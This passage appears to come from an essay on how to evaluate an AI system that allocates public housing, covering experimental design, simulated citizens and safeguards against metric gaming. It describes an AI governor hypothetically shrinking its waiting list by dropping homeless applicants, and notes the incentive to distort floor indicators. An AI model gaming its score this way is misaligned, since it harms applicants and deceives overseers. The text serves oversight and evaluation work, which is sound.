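| 8. Publish the profile beside any index | Every indicator, for every group of applicants | The index rises while a line of the profile falls |

The mandate has to state what the governor controls. This AI can't build homes, so the shortage isn't its fault, but it is responsible for choosing who gets the existing ones. If the mandate is vague, the city can blame the AI's designers for a harm while the designers blame the shortage.

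Comparing what people say with outside records corrects the mistakes an evaluator would make using either alone. In Emergence World, agents in the Grok town made about 25 open offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, so an evaluator who read only the conversations would think the town thoroughly corrupt. Akkil and colleagues checked such offers in all five towns against the voting records and the credit ledger. They confirmed two deals over votes, one of which ended in a refund, and no completed bribes. An evaluator who read only the records would have missed how often agents tried.

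An evaluator should compare the governor with no governor, with a simple rule and with the human institution it would replace. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows why the first comparison matters. Its agents play a game about contributing to a common fund, and the researchers add institutions such as a government, oversight and elections one at a time. Grok agents' cooperation rose from 16 to 100 per cent once a manager could punish them, while Claude and GPT-4o agents cooperated reliably from the start. Without the no-governor baseline, an evaluator might credit a manager of Claude or GPT-4o agents with cooperation that would have happened anyway.

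Comparing the AI with a simple rule shows whether the AI's judgement adds anything. In Tencent's allocation benchmark, random choice outscored most models. In the housing scheme, having no allocator would leave homes empty, so the date-order rule is the minimal baseline. The comparison with the existing office matters most to the city, because the city would be giving up that office.

Repeating runs is especially important for floors, because a governor that breaches a floor in one run out of ten still has about a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 runs without a breach. Thirty clean runs therefore can't rule out a breach rate of almost 10 per cent. An evaluator needs about 300 clean runs to lower that limit to 1 per cent. A single run, like the ones Emergence AI published, can show that something happens but not how often.

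The run should last long enough for the slowest harm in the score to appear. If Emergence AI had stopped the GPT-5-mini town before the first death, it would have recorded a peaceful town with ten living residents. Akkil and colleagues found that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and they suggest using early readings to predict later collapse. Those readings could give a useful warning, but a calm first week is poor evidence about harms that take years, such as lost schooling.

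### A year of the housing scheme

The city divides its 3,000 households by lottery into three groups of 1,000 and sets aside 200 comparable homes for each group. Each group starts with 150 homeless households. The office allocates the homes in one group, the date-order rule in another, and the AI in the third. At the end of the year, independent fieldworkers look for everyone who left the list without a home.

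| Invented results after one year | Office | Date-order rule | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 120 | 150 | 60 |
| Got a home | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Still waiting | 750 | 740 | 550 |
| Left the list without a home from the city | 50 | 60 | 250 |
| Homeless and still waiting | 90 | 115 | 40 |
| Homeless after leaving the list | 10 | 15 | 120 |
| Left the list and fieldworkers couldn't find them | 10 | 10 | 50 |
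| **Homeless, out of the original 1,000** | **100–110** | **130–140** | **160–210** |

The AI's own records would show the fewest complaints, the shortest waiting list and the fewest homeless households on it. These figures look good because the system dropped many homeless households from the list. It required applicants in the AI's group to confirm their details every month through an app, and it removed anyone who missed a month. People without a phone or a settled address missed it most often.

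The last row gives the best and worst cases for the missing households. Even if every missing household in the AI's group was housed and every one in the office's group was homeless, the AI's group would have 50 more homeless households, a gap of 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3. Against the date-order rule, the smallest possible gap is 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The evaluators would have to find more of the missing households before concluding that the AI did worse than that rule.

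The fall in complaints could mean better service or fewer people left to complain. Ruan and colleagues similarly note that sickness absence and the use of support services may rise because conditions have worsened or because access has improved. To interpret complaints, evaluators could ask a random sample of applicants, including those who left, whether they had grounds to complain and whether they knew how.

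Something similar happened in Indiana when the state automated its welfare applications in the late 2000s. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes how the new system treated mistakes such as a missing document as a "failure to cooperate", and how the state refused about a million applications in three years.

### Separating the governor from its circumstances

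Because the city used a lottery, the AI's bad result can't be due to harder cases, except by chance. But the lottery doesn't show whether the AI or the monthly renewals caused it. Suppose the city next tries both allocators with both renewal systems. With yearly renewal on paper, 50 households leave under the office and 60 under the AI. With monthly renewal in the app, 230 leave under the office and 250 under the AI. The app accounts for 180 to 190 departures and the AI for only 10 to 20. If the city imposed the app, replacing the AI would hardly help. If the AI introduced it, the AI is responsible, and someone should check whether its developers rewarded it for shortening the list.

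In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) found that the rules around a model often matter more than the choice of model. They had language models play institutions such as a treasury and a parliament under three stylized systems of government that differed in how they concentrated power and arranged oversight. A separate model checked the transcripts for corruption and other abuses, and its verdicts agreed substantially with human judgements on a sample of 200 excerpts. The table gives the share of runs with at least one governance failure. The labels are the researchers' own, and the systems don't represent real countries.

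| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |

Changing the system changes GPT-5-mini's rate by up to 57.5 points and Claude's by up to 70, while swapping the models changes the rate by 5 to 47.5 points. Judging by the percentages, though, each cell probably had only about ten runs, and with three failures in ten, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The overall pattern is therefore more believable than any single figure. It doesn't extend to Qwen3.5-4B, which failed in every run under every system, so better rules had no visible effect.

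An evaluator should therefore test each governor in several sets of conditions, with different populations and rules, and compare it with the baseline in each. Over $M$ sets of conditions, the average effect of governor $g$ is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(Y_{g,m} - Y_{0,m}\right)$$

Here $Y_{g,m}$ is the outcome under the governor in conditions $m$, and $Y_{0,m}$ is the outcome under the baseline in the same conditions. The published profile should list each difference separately, because a governor may help one population and harm another. This calculation isn't possible for Emergence World, because changing the model there changed both the governors and the governed.

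A city that can't hold a lottery can introduce the AI in some districts before others. Ruan and colleagues suggest a similar staggered rollout for companies, with the later units serving as a comparison group. Suppose homelessness falls by 10 households in the districts with the AI and by 12 in similar districts still waiting for it. The AI's estimated effect is two more homeless households, even though homelessness fell in the districts that had it. This estimate assumes that both sets of districts would have followed the same trend without the AI.

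### What simulated citizens can show about people

The city would rather find the problem with the app before any real family loses its place. It could first test the scheme on simulated applicants, but recent validation studies suggest that simulated people reproduce averages much better than they reproduce individuals or extremes.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with the participants in a large experiment on cooperation between neighbours in a network. In the closest model, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. But its agents varied too little, with a standard deviation in cooperation rates of 0.069 on one network, compared with 0.170 for people. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done.

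The same flattening affects well-being, which matters more for a flourishing score. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models the profiles of 93,901 real survey respondents and asked for each person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Within income groups, the standard deviation averaged about 2.2 for people's real answers and about 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 5's predictions. If satisfaction followed a bell curve around 7, about 8 per cent of people would fall below 4 with the human spread, but fewer than one in a thousand would with the simulated spread. A governor tested on this simulated population could appear to leave almost nobody miserable.

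The models broadly identified where satisfaction varies most, such as among poorer and unemployed people. A city could use them to decide where to send human interviewers. A city in a poor country should be more careful, because *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found systematic errors in places with little online presence.

Predicting particular people is harder still. For *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 92 residents of a Chinese urban community for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on issues such as parking and who should pay for a new lift. Given a resident's life story and some of their answers, the best of 18 models correctly predicted about half of the rest. A small model that the researchers trained for the task reached 51.6 per cent at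 far lower cost. Chen and colleagues favour testing policies on simulated residents before trying them on real ones, but they also warn that a single overlooked household can become a lasting source of conflict. A simulation that gets about half the answers wrong is a poor way to find that household.

**Using copies to stretch a survey.** Simulated answers can supplement a human survey even when they can't replace it. Suppose evaluators survey some residents and also have a simulated copy of every resident. They can estimate the town's average answer as

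$$\bar{Y} - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{surveyed}} - \bar{f}_{\text{all}}\right)$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average human answer, the two $\bar{f}$ terms are the average answers of the surveyed people's copies and of all the copies, and $\lambda$ sets how much the copies count. If the surveyed people's copies are happier than the rest, the survey probably reached unusually happy people, and the formula lowers the estimate. A bias shared by all the copies cancels out.

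The reduction in human answers depends on the correlation $\rho$ between people's answers and those of their copies. With very many copies and the best choice of $\lambda$, evaluators need only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ as many human answers for the same precision. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the survey, but a correlation of 0.2 would cut only four people in every hundred from it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the correlation between people and their digital twins as modest, about the same as that between height and intelligence. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins can reproduce average effects but carry little information about who differs from the average, so they don't reliably reduce the number of people a study needs.

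The city mainly wants to know what would change under the AI. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that a realistic simulation can still get this wrong. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss a test on 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulation that produces significant results this readily is weak evidence that a policy works. Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for exploration but want human data and statistical correction, as in the formula above, before anyone treats a result as confirmed.

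Results can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the layout of an agent's description but not its content. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate shifted by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's by 1 point. Each condition had 30 runs, so repetition alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Ye, Cao and colleagues want the strictest checks for simulations that inform policy.

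*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 smaller, openly available models against published human experiments. In a game about contributing to a common fund, eight of eleven models matched people in the first round, but none did at the end. A simulation could therefore look valid in a short test and then stop resembling people. Bin Tareaf concludes that societies of language model agents currently support only exploratory claims.

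Checks on the whole economy aren't enough either. Feng and colleagues validated SimCity by confirming that it reproduces familiar patterns, such as the links between unemployment, inflation and output. An economy can follow all of those patterns whether or not homeless applicants drop off a housing list. The closest study to the housing problem, *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026), was a pilot on a single scenario and concluded that the agents weren't ready to support real policymaking.

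Simulated citizens are still useful for finding faults in the governor and in the score. If the AI raises its score in a simulation by striking people off the list, the loophole is real even if the simulated applicants are unrealistic. But the city would learn little from a passing result about how real applicants would cope with the app.

### Auditing with the score or training on it

In an audit, the evaluator runs the governor, publishes the results and leaves people to decide what to do about them. If a developer uses the score as a training target instead, there is a much greater risk that the governor will game it.

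An audit can become a training target without anyone planning it. If a developer submits 100 equally good versions of a governor and keeps the top scorer, chance alone will put the winner's score about 2.5 standard errors above its true level. Evaluators can prevent much of this by limiting submissions and retesting the winner under new conditions.

Ruan and colleagues propose uses of both kinds. For judging policies and AI systems they define Return on Flourishing, modelled on return on investment:

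$$\text{RoF} = \frac{\Delta F}{C} = \frac{F_{t+1} - F_t}{C_t}$$

$F$ is a weighted sum of six dimensions of well-being, from physical to planetary, and $C$ is the resources invested. The measure usefully takes resources into account. But the formula compares flourishing before and after, while Ruan and colleagues say elsewhere that it should be compared with what would have happened otherwise. In the staggered rollout above, the before-and-after version would have credited the AI with an improvement that happened faster without it.

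The ratio of flourishing to cost can also mislead. A scheme that adds 10 units of flourishing for £1 million scores higher than one that adds 50 for £10 million, even if the city needs the larger scheme and can afford it. Wasting more money on a harmful scheme improves its ratio, because −10 divided by 10 is −1, which is higher than −10 divided by 5, or −2. Evaluators should therefore publish the change in flourishing and the cost alongside the ratio.

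For training, Ruan and colleagues propose the objective

$$R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$$

where $\Pi$ is profit, output or another conventional goal, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. They expect $\beta$ to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant. They also state that their framework is not "a ready-made universal reward function", and that it first needs calibration, independent validation and democratic control. These positions are compatible if $R$ is a long-term aim, but a developer in a hurry could easily take the equation and leave the warning behind.

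The equation lets gains offset losses at two levels. A gain of $\beta/\alpha$ units in $\Pi$ offsets the loss of one unit of flourishing. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes that trade-off, but within $F$ a gain in spiritual well-being can still offset worse health.

Later in the paper, Ruan and colleagues set five conditions for approving an AI system or expanding its use:

- its overall return is positive compared with what would otherwise have happened
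- no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold
- no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss
- the result holds under different weights, measures and time periods
- the system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

In one hypothetical example, a firm's AI raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, while workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The firm would have to redesign the work before expanding the system.

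As rules for approval, these conditions fix most of the compensation problem, because no gain elsewhere can buy a breach of a threshold. Some remains, since losses above the thresholds are still open to trade and a group's average can hide one ruined household. As a repair to the training objective, they don't work, because none of them appears in $R$. A system trained on $R$ would learn the trade-offs in the weighted sum, and the conditions would only determine whether anybody used the result. A developer could build two of them into training by maximizing $R$ subject to

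$$F_{jg} \geq f_{jg} \quad \text{for every dimension } j \text{ and group } g$$

where $f_{jg}$ is the lowest acceptable level. That would stop the system from openly trading away a minimum, but it would also give the system a strong reason to distort the figures that show whether it has met one.

The best argument for training on flourishing is that a developer has to train a governor on something. If flourishing is excluded, the housing AI may learn from processing speed alone, which is worse. A sensible compromise is to train on a few indicators closely tied to the mandate, with floors, and to reserve the wider score for audits. In the housing scheme, the developer might reward the AI for placing the neediest households, while auditors separately track homelessness among everyone on the original list.

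### Protections against gaming

**Independent data** is the most valuable protection, because most of the others depend on it. The housing AI controls the waiting list, so the evaluators need shelter counts and interviews that it can't edit, collected by people whose pay doesn't depend on the result. Even accurately recorded interviews can be wrong, because frightened applicants may not tell fieldworkers the truth.

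**Withholding or rotating indicators** makes it risky for a governor to neglect any of them. Suppose the evaluators have 40 indicators and measure a random ten each quarter. A neglected indicator then has a 68 per cent chance of being measured at least once in a year. Residents should know the standards that apply to their governor, so the evaluators can publish all 40 indicators and keep only the next draw secret. Rotation won't detect a harm that none of the 40 covers.

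Random audits catch common failures but often miss rare ones. If 5 per cent of the AI's refusals are wrong, a thorough check of 100 random refusals will almost certainly find at least one. If only 0.2 per cent are wrong, the chance of finding one is about 18 per cent. Auditors should therefore check extra cases among the people most at risk, such as applicants with no address. They should also choose cases after the AI has decided them, so that it can't handle the audited cases more carefully than the rest.

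**Scoring against thresholds** removes the reward for pushing an indicator to extremes. If the threshold is answering 95 per cent of applications within a month, an AI that has reached it gains nothing by rushing the rest. The pressure is then greatest at the threshold, as it was for Chinese officials with veto targets. A cluster of results just above the threshold is a warning sign, so evaluators should look at the whole distribution as well as the pass rate.

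**A right to contest** gives each applicant the reasons for a decision and an appeal to a person who can reverse it. Appeals also give evaluators evidence from the people most likely to notice a mistake. Evaluators shouldn't lower the governor's score for receiving appeals, because that would reward it for discouraging them. A better check is to compare the error rate in appealed decisions with the rate in a random sample of decisions that weren't appealed.

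Winning individual appeals isn't enough if the rule stays the same. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes by averaging the annual income in their tax records, then demanded repayment of supposed debts. From 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that raising debts this way was unlawful. The government didn't appeal, the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the method stayed in use until late 2019. In the housing scheme, a successful appeal against the monthly app should trigger a review of everyone the app removed.

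### Whether a good score gives an AI the right to govern

Suppose the city fixes the app, and the AI then does better than the office on every indicator without breaching a floor. Some residents may still object that nobody gave a machine authority over them. The philosopher David Estlund put the general point in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour, for example, has no right to take your money just because they would manage it better than you do.

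Joseph Raz's theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is more favourable to expert rule. He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves. A good score is evidence that an AI governor meets this condition. But Raz also held that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and evaluators can't identify those matters from a score of outcomes.

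A score can't confer authority, as the objection says, but it can support a decision to delegate or justify ending the arrangement. A council can delegate allocating homes to an AI much as it does to an office, provided the law allows it and named officials remain answerable. The same standard applies to human institutions, so if the existing office is lawful but leaves families outdoors, its legal authority is no reason to ignore a better method.

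Residents should also help set the mandate and the floors. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't simulate a population for policy purposes without its participation or accountability for how the results are used. The case for participation is stronger when the AI will actually allocate people's homes.

Delegation also requires that people can take the power back, which elections don't guarantee. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, when all the agents came from the same family of models, the first elected manager stayed in power indefinitely. The city can test this by switching the housing AI off for a month each year and having the office staff allocate the homes. If they no longer know how, the council can't in practice dismiss the AI, however good its score is.
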